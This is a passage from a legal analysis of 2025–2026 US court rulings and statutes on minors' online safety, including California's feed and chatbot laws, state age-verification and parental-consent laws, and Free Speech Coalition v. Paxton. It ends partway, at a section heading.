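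The court didn't decide whether the feeds are speech. Nelson described a spectrum on which an algorithm that carries out people's editorial instructions is more likely to be expressive, while one that responds only to what users do online probably isn't. A judge has to know how a feed works to place it on that spectrum. NetChoice had given details of only three of its members' platforms, so it couldn't bring the claim on their behalf. It also hadn't surveyed the other services the law covers. In a footnote, the court called AI "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own".

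### The feed as a mirror

Meta, Google and TikTok responded by suing in their own names and gave Davila evidence about how their feeds work. On 5 August 2026 he again refused to block the rules on feeds. His *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) divides the process into two steps.

Each company first removes or demotes posts that violate its standards, such as hate speech or sexual images. Software then ranks the remaining posts for each user. Meta's system, for example, estimates how likely a person is to like, comment on or finish watching a post, and combines those estimates into a single score. The companies argued that the finished feed carries a message, roughly that they think the user will find these posts interesting.

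Davila accepted that the first step can be protected speech. YouTube's rule against content that promotes voter suppression, for example, reflects a moral judgment that such content is bad. He found no such judgment in the second step, the ranking. YouTube may recommend cat videos to a user even if its executives have no opinion about cats. He called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Engineers had programmed the system to find something interesting, but the algorithm determined what that was. SB 976 regulates only the second step, so the companies can still exclude whatever they dislike.

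The companies also cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records for marketing. Davila replied that the drug companies already had a message, and the records helped them deliver it more effectively. In his view, the platforms had no message of their own to tailor.

This last step is the weakest part of the order. YouTube says it ranks videos for long-term satisfaction and tries to predict what a person will find valuable. It could have maximised clicks instead, and the feed would look different. A librarian who recommends novels based on what a reader has enjoyed is also predicting that reader's tastes, and most people would still call the recommendation speech. Davila's best answer is that the librarian knows something about the novels, while the ranking system, as he describes it,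 chooses without understanding the content.

The mirror metaphor also fits poorly with California's view that the product is dangerous. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that the state told Davila about a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video appeared in her feed. If she had shown no interest in such dares, the feed did more than reflect her interests. Still, a product can shape what people want without expressing an idea, so California's argument about harm doesn't necessarily contradict its argument about speech.

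Two months earlier, Judge Hinkle had held in the Florida case that the First Amendment covers "mixed curation". Davila instead separated the influence of human standards from that of the algorithm, and held that the presence of some content moderation doesn't make "the entire feed" expressive. Differences between the laws explain part of the disagreement, since Florida's restricted content moderation and California's did not. But the judges also read *Moody* differently, and an appeals court will probably have to choose between their readings.

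Davila gave less attention to the rights of the young people who watch the feeds. He held that SB 976 doesn't deprive them of any video because they can still search for it. The companies had relied on *United States v. Playboy* (2000), but the law in that case led most cable operators to drop sexual channels for two-thirds of the day, and viewers couldn't get the programmes at all during those hours. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights, Users’ Interests*, objects that SB 976 makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently. This is a real burden, because YouTube has 20 billion videos and a teenager can't search for a musician she has never heard of. But it is much smaller than the burden of a ban, and a state might be able to justify it under intermediate scrutiny.

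This reasoning applies poorly to a law that forbids a chatbot from giving a particular answer. If a feed doesn't recommend a video, users can still search for it on the same service, but they can't search for an answer the chatbot never wrote. A chatbot trained on a written behaviour policy is also closer to the expressive end of Nelson's spectrum than a feed ranked by viewing history is. Davila's order is more useful to a state that wants to limit the personal data a chatbot may use.

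The order is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the result. Later in August he refused to suspend the rules during the companies' appeal because they hadn't shown irreparable harm (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In September the companies took the same request to the appeals court (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026).

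### One hour a day in California and Virginia

SB 976 also includes a time limit, which Davila left in force. Companies must give parents a way to limit a child's time on an addictive feed, and the limit is one hour a day unless a verified parent changes it. YouTube argued that this burdened protected speech. Davila rejected the argument because it depended on the feeds being speech, and he had just held that they probably weren't. He also rejected a claim that "verified parent" is vague, because the meaning of "verify" is easy to look up.

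Virginia's SB 854 sets a default limit of one hour a day for users under 16, covering the whole social media platform, which a parent can raise or lower. NetChoice sued, and in February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia blocked the law. The court accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting children from compulsive use of social media. But it held that the law was content-based because its definition of social media excludes services that mainly offer news, sports, entertainment or other material chosen by the provider. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, and the court found it poorly tailored to the problem.

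Virginia's time limit is a poor fit for the concern about compulsive use. A 15-year-old could watch dramas on a streaming service all evening but would have to stop watching chemistry lectures on YouTube after an hour. The limit would also cut off messages from his friends and videos he had searched for, although that concern is strongest for features that keep supplying something new. In California, he could still search and watch the accounts he follows after his hour with the personalised feed ran out.

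California's limit could still be struck down despite these differences. If the Ninth Circuit decides that the feeds are speech, Davila's reason for upholding the limit no longer holds. California could then argue that the limit is content-neutral and leaves plenty of other ways to watch the same videos, much as the rule on private accounts lets a teenager send any message to friends, but it would still have to explain why it chose one hour.

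### Arkansas and liability for harmful design

The blocked provision of Arkansas's Act 901 covered design features that would cause a user to develop an eating disorder, buy illegal drugs, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. Although the provision refers only to design, the judge in *NetChoice v. Griffin* treated it as content-based.

Whether a feature causes an eating disorder probably depends on the content it shows. A recommendation system that shows a girl hiking videos probably won't give her one, but the same system might if it shows her posts that praise starvation. The company could therefore comply with the rule on eating disorders only by examining posts and suppressing some of them. Addiction fits this explanation less well, because endless scrolling or constant notifications might encourage compulsive use whatever the posts are about. A separate rule on addiction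 would have had a better chance of being content-neutral.

Act 900 of 2025 shows why that might not be enough. A judge blocked it as vague in April 2026. The act banned practices that evoke addiction or compulsive behaviour in minors but didn't identify those practices, so a company would have to guess whether a daily puzzle, a cliffhanger or a message from a friend might lead some teenager to check the app compulsively. Nelson had warned about almost exactly this kind of rule when he distinguished California's defined "addictive feed" from a simple ban on addictive algorithms.

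The words "a user" in Act 901 create the same difficulty that Smith found in California's "a child", because vulnerable people can react badly to features that most people enjoy. In an injury suit, the court considers what happened to one person and whether the company should have foreseen it, but a statute that threatens penalties in advance has to specify what companies must change. This difference may be why the families' claims in *Garcia* got further than Arkansas's rules did, although no court has finally decided whether the First Amendment limits those claims.

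### Why some rules stood

The rules that survived on their merits describe something a company can identify in its own software, such as whether a feed uses a person's viewing history or whether strangers can see a minor's posts. Nobody can check in the same way whether a feature is materially detrimental to a child. But a clear rule can still fail, as the rule on like counts did because it hid one specific fact from users.

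How much speech a rule leaves available also matters. Private accounts don't restrict what teenagers can say to their friends, and the limits on feeds don't remove any posts. But Virginia's default time limit would have ended a child's access to an entire platform for the day unless a parent intervened.

Courts blocked Virginia's time limit and California's rule on like counts even though parents could override both. Parental control, which legislators often treat as a safeguard, therefore doesn't explain the results. Justice Scalia had made a related point in *Brown*, writing that a law requiring parental consent still imposes the government's authority. An override reduces the burden on speech, but the state must still justify the default it chose.

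Some rules stood only because NetChoice brought the wrong kind of case or too little evidence. This is true of the design code's coverage and its age estimation rule, and was true of SB 976's rules on feeds until the companies sued for themselves. The Ninth Circuit only declined to block most of SB 976 at an early stage, although Johnson writes that it "upheld" the law. The decision on private accounts is more useful to legislators because the court applied a First Amendment test to the rule and found that it probably passed, although that decision was also preliminary.

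### The suits against AB 1709

California's AB 1709 will test several of these distinctions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It restricts personalised feeds and autoplay for users under 16, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). The statute calls the features it targets "psychologically exploitative".

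On 4 November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate but coordinated suits in San Jose, San Francisco and Los Angeles, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Social media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids*. They argue that the law violates the First Amendment by overriding their editorial choices, and that it takes decisions away from parents. They also rely on Section 230. Google says the law would "break the systems we've built" to help children find suitable videos. By suing in their own names, the companies avoid the problem that defeated NetChoice's claim on behalf of its members. Apparently no court had ruled on the three suits by early December 2026.

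The restriction on autoplay looks easier to defend than the one on feeds. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap, and a company would have trouble showing that this expresses an idea. Turning autoplay off also doesn't prevent the company from recommending that video or the child from watching it.

Whether AB 1709's restriction on feeds survives depends heavily on whether other judges accept Davila's reasoning. They don't have to follow him, and the Ninth Circuit may reject his reasoning in the SB 976 appeal. The companies' complaint about parents could also be stronger against AB 1709. SB 976 lets a parent approve a personalised feed. If AB 1709 doesn't, California can't defend it as a way of helping parents enforce their own decisions, and would have to show that under-16s need protection even when their parents disagree.

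The phrase "psychologically exploitative" shouldn't matter much in itself, because Nelson held that a legislature may use a loaded label if the law defines it by concrete features. If AB 1709 also lets officials decide for themselves which other features exploit children, that provision would have the same weakness as Arkansas's ban on evoking addiction.

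## Age checks before and after Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, 2023 to 2026

AB 1709's limits on feeds apply only to users under 16, so a company has to find out which users those are. Because a website can't see its visitors, a law that requires it to treat children differently may lead it to check everyone's age. Some adults will refuse because they have no suitable document, distrust the site or don't want their names attached to what they read. They then lose access to speech the state never meant to keep from them.

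How much a law burdens adults depends on its wording. If its duties apply only to users a company *knows* to be minors, the company may not need to check anyone's age. California's design code lets companies skip age estimation if they give every user the protections meant for children. The burden is heaviest when a law requires a company to verify each user's age before granting access.

### Ways of finding out a user's age

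Age assurance is the general term for these methods. The more reliable ones usually require the user to reveal more.

| Method | What it reveals | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typing in a date of birth | Only what the user chooses to enter | Children lie |
| Government ID | Name, photograph, exact age and often an address | Adults without ID can't get in, and a child may borrow a parent's |
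| Records of a job, mortgage or other transaction | Identity and some personal history | Young adults may have few records |
| Credit card | Name and card details | Some adults have no card, and some children can use one |
| Estimate from a face | An image of the user | It is least reliable near the age limit |
| Estimate from behaviour | Whatever the software has to analyse | A teacher may write about the same homework as her pupils |
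| Signal from a device | An age range | It is wrong if someone entered a false age or lent out the device |

Software that estimates age from a face, like a shop assistant judging by sight, can rarely tell a 16-year-old from a 17-year-old. An operator can set the software to pass only people who look well over 18 and ask everyone else for ID. Fewer children will get through, but many 19-year-olds will have to show ID.

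The operator can hire another company to check the licence and report only whether the user is old enough, so the operator doesn't have to see the document. This matters more for a chatbot than for most websites, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. A leak that linked names to those conversations would be far worse than a leaked list of visitors to a news site.

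California's AB 1043, signed in October 2025, requires operating systems to ask whoever sets up an account for the user's age or date of birth, starting on 1 January 2027. Apps then receive a signal that puts the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and adult. Nobody has to show ID, so the signal is only as accurate as the answer, which may come from a parent or a child. The law is also designed for apps, so a chatbot that a child opens in a web browser may not receive the signal.

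AB 1043 places little burden on adults, who type in a birthday once, and it doesn't itself block anyone from any content. Its main effect is that an app developer that receives the age signal is generally treated as knowing the user's age range, so it can't easily claim ignorance when another law protects known minors. For example, California requires companion chatbots to show reminders every three hours to users the operator knows are minors.

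### The Texas law on sexual websites

The leading case on age checks concerns a much narrower law, Texas's H.B. 1181 of 2023. It applies to commercial websites if more than a third of their content is "sexual material harmful to minors". Texas defined that term by adapting the adult obscenity test to minors, as New York had in *Ginsberg*. These sites must use government ID or transactional data to verify that each visitor is an adult. A site that knowingly fails to do so faces penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if a minor sees the material.

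A pornography industry trade association, several website companies and a performer sued. Judge David Ezra blocked the law before it took effect, partly because he thought Texas had less restrictive ways to protect children. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the age checks but rejected a requirement to display health warnings, which it considered compelled speech, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*.

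In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Justice Clarence Thomas started from the settled rule that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them. He reasoned that the power to set an age limit includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as requiring proof of age. Texans already need such proof to buy alcohol, get a tattoo or obtain a handgun licence. He concluded that nobody, adult or child, has a right to see this material without first proving their age.

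Adults have a right to see this material once they have proved their age, and Thomas accepted that the check burdens that right. But he considered the burden incidental because the law was aimed at children's access to unprotected speech. He compared the law to the ban on destroying draft cards, which the Court upheld in 1968 even though it also stopped people from burning the cards in protest. The age checks therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny.

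Thomas also worried that applying strict scrutiny to online age checks would endanger the checks in shops. Most states require age checks for buying sexual material in person, and nobody in the case could name a challenge to those rules. But he counted only one speech law that the Court had ever held to trigger strict scrutiny and satisfy it, a ban on material support for foreign terrorist groups.

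Texas had asked for the even more lenient rational basis test. Thomas rejected that test because it would let a state use age checks as an excuse to keep adults away from lawful speech. Texas conceded that it couldn't demand a sworn statement from each visitor's biological parent.

The choice of test largely decided the case. Unlike the government in *Ashcroft*, Texas didn't have to show that filters on family computers would work less well than its law. It also didn't matter that children could still find pornography through search engines and social media, because a state may deal with one part of a problem at a time.

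The Court was less thorough about privacy. Thomas wrote that websites and the companies they hire to check ages have "every incentive" to reassure users. Even if that is true, hackers can still steal records from a company that tries to protect them.

### How Thomas dealt with the earlier internet cases

The Court had applied strict scrutiny in both *Reno* and *Ashcroft*, but Thomas read them as cases about bans. Both laws treated an age check only as a defence, and many speakers covered by the law in *Reno* had no workable way to check ages. Under the law in *Ashcroft*, a prosecutor could still charge a publisher who had checked every visitor, and the publisher would have to raise the defence at trial, whereas under the Texas law the state must prove that the site failed to check.

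He added that the government had conceded in *Ashcroft* that strict scrutiny applied, so the Court had no reason to examine that question closely. Internet access had also spread since two in five American households had it at home in 1999, and by 2024, 95% of teenagers had access to a smartphone.

Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She agreed that Texas had a compelling interest in protecting children and thought its law might well pass strict scrutiny. But she wanted Texas to show that it couldn't protect children equally well while interfering less with what adults read. She argued that a law burdens speech directly when it singles out that speech by its content and makes adults identify themselves before seeing it, and that the Court had applied strict scrutiny to such laws four times before.

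Kagan's argument about *Ashcroft* is more convincing, at least from a reader's point of view. An adult trying to open a page could have faced much the same credit card check under either law. The difference Thomas identified mainly affects publishers, who had more reason to fear prosecution under the older law. Thomas's other point, about the government's concession, is stronger, because a court's statement on an undisputed question carries less weight.

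*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, an article published by the Cato Institute, finds it hard to reconcile the majority's holding that adults have no right to see this material without an age check with its holding that a burden on speech can receive a more lenient test than a ban. Thomas answered part of this objection in a footnote that may matter more for chatbots than anything else in the opinion. He agreed with Kagan that for fully protected speech, the difference between a ban and a burden doesn't affect the test. The difference matters only for speech such as pornography, which a state may keep from children but not from adults.

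### Services with mostly lawful speech

The holding in Paxton covers age checks on material that is obscene for minors. It doesn't allow a state to require proof of age for a news site, a dictionary or a chatbot that helps with homework, because minors have a right to use those. If most of the speech behind an age check is lawful for everyone, the burden on adults can't be incidental to keeping unprotected speech from children.

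The Court also left open whether a Texas website with both kinds of speech had to check ages for everything it published or only for its sexual pages, which the two sides disputed. Thomas reasoned that even if the law required a check for everything, and that was unconstitutional, the challengers hadn't tried to show that enough websites would separate their content to make the whole law invalid. He also didn't decide whether "harmful to minors" means harmful to a 17-year-old or to any younger child, though he doubted that the difference mattered much for material this explicit.

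Suppose a chatbot helps with chemistry and, in a separate mode, writes explicit erotica. *Paxton* strongly supports an age check for the erotica if a court would consider it obscene for minors. A check for the whole service would also stop a 16-year-old from getting help with chemistry, so the state would need another justification. H.B. 1181 probably wouldn't apply to the chatbot unless more than a third of what it published was sexual material, and it is unclear how to measure that share when the chatbot writes something new for each user.

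### Mississippi and Florida

States have required age checks or parental consent for services that carry mostly lawful speech. A 2024 Mississippi law requires social media services to make commercially reasonable efforts to verify users' ages and to get a parent's consent before a minor opens an account. A federal judge blocked the state from enforcing it against several NetChoice members, but the Fifth Circuit allowed enforcement during the appeal without giving reasons.

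NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to block Mississippi's social media age-verification law. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to block Mississippi social media age-verification law* reports that NetChoice argued the law put substantial barriers between users and protected speech, and that Mississippi replied that NetChoice had met none of the requirements for emergency relief. The Court refused the request in August 2025 without explanation.

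Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the Court's refusal to block Mississippi's law, which left the state free to enforce it, but he wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional under the Court's precedents. He voted against NetChoice only because it hadn't shown that the balance of harms favoured it at that stage. No other justice joined his opinion, and the Court's order doesn't show whether any of them agreed with him.

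Florida's HB 3 bars children under 14 from having accounts on social media platforms that use features such as endless scrolling and autoplay and have many young users who spend hours a day on them. At 14 and 15, children need a parent's consent. In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, let the state enforce HB 3 during an appeal, with a dissent. The majority considered the law content-neutral because it defines the covered platforms by their features and patterns of use, and found that it would probably pass intermediate scrutiny.

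HB 3 is better aimed at compulsive use than a law covering every site where people can post. But it bars a 13-year-old from having an account even if her parents approve, and without an account she can't post, reply or join a group. In its order, the Eleventh Circuit only predicted how the appeal would come out.

### The Texas app store law

Texas went much further in its App Store Accountability Act of 2025. App stores must verify the age of every user in Texas, and a minor needs a parent's consent for each download or purchase. Parents can't give blanket consent, even for a 17-year-old. If an app changes materially, the store must ask the parent again. Developers must give every app an age rating and explain the rating.

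Judge Robert Pitman of the Western District of Texas blocked the Act on 23 December 2025, nine days before it was due to take effect. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2025), he compared it to a law requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door and to get a parent's permission before a teenager could enter and again before she bought a book.

Pitman applied strict scrutiny because the Act exempted some apps, including those for emergency services and college entrance tests, and because Texas had admitted that it wanted to shield minors from speech it considered harmful. He found the Act far too broad. Texas had no evidence that teenagers suffer from using a weather app or a dictionary, and the state acknowledged that it could have targeted apps with addictive features. He also found the Act too narrow, since a child could reach much of the same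 material through a browser already on the phone. He thought the Act would fail intermediate scrutiny as well, because there was no evidence connecting its methods to its goals.

The Fifth Circuit paused Pitman's order on 28 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026), and explained why a week later in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). The judges treated downloads of even free apps as commercial transactions because users give their data in exchange and accept terms of service. Speech that proposes a commercial transaction gets intermediate scrutiny at most. The judges also thought that Pitman had misread the exemptions, which apply only to parental consent and could be removed without affecting the rest of the Act. Judge Catharina Haynes agreed to let Texas enforce the Act but didn't join the reasoning.

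The commercial argument is strongest for terms of service, since a state has an ordinary interest in stopping a company from holding a 12-year-old to a contract that waives her right to sue. The argument is weaker for the app itself. California's law in *Brown* also regulated sales and rentals, yet the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny because of what was being sold. The Fifth Circuit didn't mention *Brown*. Texas can point out that its Act covers all apps, violent or not. This makes the Act more neutral, but it also restricts much more speech.

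The challengers then went to the Supreme Court. According to the Free Speech Center's *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing law requiring age verification*, the students among them argued that parents have a right to supervise children "as they see fit, not as the government tells them", and Texas warned that a child with a tablet could agree to the sale of her data without her parents' knowledge. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 the Court issued an unsigned order, without reasons, letting Texas enforce the Act while the lawsuits continue.

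This Act is the most important of the new age laws for chatbot companies. The others mostly cover services that let users communicate with one another, which ordinary chatbots don't do. The Texas Act covers any app, so a 17-year-old needs a parent's permission to download ChatGPT. The Act could also complicate updates. The Fifth Circuit read a "material" change as one that could influence whether a parent lets a child keep using the app. A new voice for a chatbot might not qualify, but a new memory feature or romantic persona probably would.

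### Three judges, three views in Ohio

Ohio requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 agrees to a social media platform's terms of service. A trial judge struck the law down in 2025, but the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, reversed that decision on 18 June 2026 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*. The way the judges voted makes the ruling a smaller victory for consent laws than it first appears.

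Judge Eric Clay found the law content-based because it exempts some news sites and tells officials to consider a site's subject matter, music and celebrities when deciding whether children are likely to use it. He applied strict scrutiny and was the only one of the three judges to find that the law satisfied the First Amendment. Judge Alice Batchelder doubted that strict scrutiny was the right test and didn't decide whether the law was constitutional. She voted for Ohio because NetChoice hadn't done the comparison *Moody* requires for a facial challenge. Judge Ritz dissented and would have struck the law down under strict scrutiny.

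Clay distinguished *Brown* on the ground that Ohio doesn't restrict any particular ideas and had better evidence of harm than California did. He also thought that a parent's involvement would itself reduce the risks of social media, whatever the parent's values. This second argument is the most promising defence of a consent law, because it means the state isn't simply enforcing its own disapproval unless a parent overrides it. But Ohio's law requires a parent to agree only once, and Clay himself noted that parents needn't monitor their children's use afterwards, so the law does little for a child who develops harmful habits months later.

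Clay's treatment of the evidence is also hard to reconcile with *Brown*, where Justice Scalia put the risk of uncertain evidence on the state. Clay relied on a "potentially significant connection" between social media and harms such as depression, and faulted NetChoice for not showing that other media do the same damage. But he limited his reasoning to the dangers of unsupervised social media, and wrote that he wasn't endorsing consent rules that censor information about American history or medical services.

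Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice couldn't rely on the rights of the children who use its members' platforms. Clay reasoned that the companies profit from the very habits Ohio considers harmful, so they might argue for a freedom that a well-informed child wouldn't want. In *Garcia*, by contrast, Judge Conway had let Character Technologies rely on its users' rights. The disagreement could hurt chatbot companies, because their users often have a stronger claim than they do. Teenagers can avoid the problem by suing in their own names, as students did in Texas.

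The judges said little about adults. The Ohio law doesn't mention age checks, and the state's lawyer called it a "self-reporting statute" under which a platform needn't investigate a child who lies. FIRE's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, however, describes the law as requiring everyone to verify their age. If the state's reading is correct, the law poses little risk to adults, but a child can avoid it by entering a false birthday.

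Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, calls the ruling that reinstated Ohio's parental-consent law an unusual setback for NetChoice. NetChoice said it would appeal (So, 2026, *Split Cincinnati court rules to reinstate Ohio law on parental consent*).

### Nebraska and the parents' dashboard

Nine days after the Ohio ruling, Judge John Gerrard of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska blocked his state's age checks and consent rule. He noted that Nebraska's law, unlike Ohio's, didn't mention contracts, and that the state had no evidence that contracts were causing the mental health crisis. He also rejected the argument that a state may restrict speech to support parents. His appeals court had rejected that justification in 2003, in a case about a local rule on violent video games.

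Nebraska argued that its law was milder than California's in *Brown* because a child could open an account with a parent's permission. Gerrard replied that California's video game law had also let parents give permission, and that the Supreme Court had counted this against the law. He did accept that Nebraska parents needed more help than parents had in 2011. The game industry's ratings already worked fairly well then, whereas children can easily lie about their age online or use an account away from home.

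He left in force the rules that make platforms show parents a child's posts and private messages. These rules let parents supervise a child but don't require them to, so in his view the government had made no decision that parents would have to override. The rules apply to users whom a platform knows or reasonably believes to be minors, so they can partly work without the blocked age checks.

Gerrard gave this point only a paragraph, and the two sides had argued it only briefly. He found the rules narrowly tailored to the harms of unmonitored use, although the state's main expert report cited no scientific evidence on parental monitoring. He did not discuss the effect on the child's own speech. A teenager who knows her father can read her messages may not tell a friend that he hits her. The same worry would apply to chatbots, perhaps more strongly, since some teenagers ask them things they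 wouldn't tell anyone they know. An alert about suicide risk would reveal much less than a full transcript.

### Where the courts disagree

| Law | Test | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi, social media | None stated by the Supreme Court | Enforceable during the appeal | No reasons given; Kavanaugh relied on the balance of harms |
| Florida HB 3 | Intermediate | Enforceable during the appeal | The law targets features and patterns of use |
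| Texas app stores, trial court | Strict | Blocked | It covers nearly all apps without evidence that they cause harm |
| Texas app stores, Fifth Circuit | Intermediate at most | Enforceable during the appeal | Downloads are commercial transactions |
| Ohio, social media | Strict, for two of three judges | Ohio won | One judge found the law well tailored; another found the facial challenge unproved |
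| Nebraska, age checks and consent | Strict | Blocked | The law covers platforms without the harmful features |
| Nebraska, parents' dashboard | Not clearly stated | Enforceable | It helps parents without requiring permission to speak |

Much of the disagreement concerns what these laws regulate. The Fifth Circuit focused on the purchase, while Pitman focused on the books, news and music it gives access to. Judges who focus on the transaction tend to uphold the law, and those who focus on the speech tend to ask why a state needs to restrict so much of it. Pitman quoted *Free Speech Coalition* to support strict scrutiny, and the Fifth Circuit quoted it to support intermediate scrutiny. The decision doesn't settle the matter, because the Texas age check in that case restricted access to speech that was unprotected for minors.

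Exemptions explain some of the other differences. Judges applied strict scrutiny to Ohio's law because it exempted news sites and to Nebraska's because it exempted career sites, while Florida's law defined platforms mainly by what they do. A state that wants age checks for chatbots could follow Florida and apply them to products with specified features, such as a persistent romantic persona. It would still have to explain why protecting children from those features requires age checks for the whole product. The operator could perhaps switch the features off for everyone who hasn't shown that they are an adult, so that an adult who only wanted help with a tax return wouldn't have to show ID.

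By early December 2026, the Supreme Court had apparently not fully ruled on an age or consent law for general online services. It has let Mississippi and Texas enforce such laws for now, without explaining in either order whether they are constitutional. Companies in those states must therefore comply, and a teenager whose parents refuse permission loses access long before any court decides whether she had a right to it.

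## The chatbot statutes of 2025 and 2026

California wrote SB 243 specifically for chatbots, whereas most of the recent age laws cover services where people talk to one another. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, so a company can't avoid the law by calling its product an assistant. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify. The definition excludes customer service bots, video game characters and standalone voice devices.

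Some of the duties protect users of any age. An operator must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. It also needs a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users the operator knows to be minors, the law adds the three-hourly reminders, which must also suggest a break, and requires reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

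According to TechNet, an industry group, early versions of the bill required outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement after companies objected to the cost and the risk to trade secrets. Governing reported that the bill narrowed considerably and lost supporters. KPBS (2025) reported that by the time Newsom signed it, a group representing tech companies backed it and child safety advocates preferred a different bill.

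### AB 1064 and the veto

The advocates preferred AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. As introduced, it would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children and required developers to classify their systems by the harm they could do, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The final version was narrower and would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or violence, or engaging in sexually explicit interactions.

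California's attorney general urged Newsom to sign the bill. Meta opposed it, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that it would threaten innovation and put California companies at a disadvantage, according to a newspaper story republished by ArcaMax.

Newsom vetoed it. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but warned that the bill might unintentionally lead to a "total ban" on minors' use of the products. The words "foreseeably capable" explain his concern, because a developer can hardly show that a model will never produce a harmful reply. A court could have read the phrase to cover only the harms a careful developer would expect, but a company facing penalties might have barred minors before any court ruled. Later that month Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18.

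Supporters of the bill blamed lobbying for its defeat. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored it, titled its response *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*. Bauer-Kahan was angry that OpenAI announced plans to allow erotica for verified adults less than a day after the industry's victory, according to her office's statement, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025).

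### The ballot measure

Common Sense Media and OpenAI each proposed a California ballot measure on children and chatbots, and on 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the act would require age assurance, prohibit advertising targeted at children, and prevent chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance. It would also have required alerts to parents in some cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026).

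Other child safety groups objected to the measure's contents and to OpenAI's part in writing it. Children Now said it had "numerous loopholes" and would be hard to enforce. Business groups also wanted the legislature to handle the subject, because they could negotiate there. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold. Legislators built on its framework in two parallel bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, the second of which became Adam's Law.

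### Who must comply with Adam's Law

The legislature named the law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and treats everyone under 18 as a child. It exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use and employers that offer one only to their staff. It has no similar exemption for schools, so a homework chatbot for 12-year-olds could be covered if it can also meet their social needs and sustain a relationship.

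Every operator must choose between finding out users' ages and protecting everyone as if they were children. An operator that checks ages starts with the signal that AB 1043 requires devices to send. If the signal doesn't work, as may happen in a web browser, the operator must use the standard in California's 2024 law on social media feeds. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the attorney general's proposed rules under the 2024 law would accept a government ID or an age estimate based on the user's face, but not the user's own statement of age.

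An operator that doesn't check ages must give adults the children's version, including its restrictions on what the chatbot says. It can change the default settings for a user only once it actually knows that the user is an adult.

A company can also exclude children. It must then comply with the rule on ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it is exempt from nearly all the other requirements. This option could appeal to a small company whose users are mostly adults.

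### Risk assessments and crises

From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The harms it must consider are:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a "reasonable child";
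- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

The assessment must describe how the operator tested for these harms and cite the research it used. The operator must also publish a child safety policy.

The crisis protocol must reduce any material risk that the chatbot will promote suicide or self-harm to a child, and must provide a referral to a crisis service. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis line such as 988, or both. It can't notify the parent if this might put the child in serious danger, and if it does notify the parent, it must tell the child that it is doing so.

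When there is a credible threat, an operator that offers the crisis line doesn't also have to notify a parent, although Padilla's office described the law as requiring that notice. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

### Memory, notifications and time

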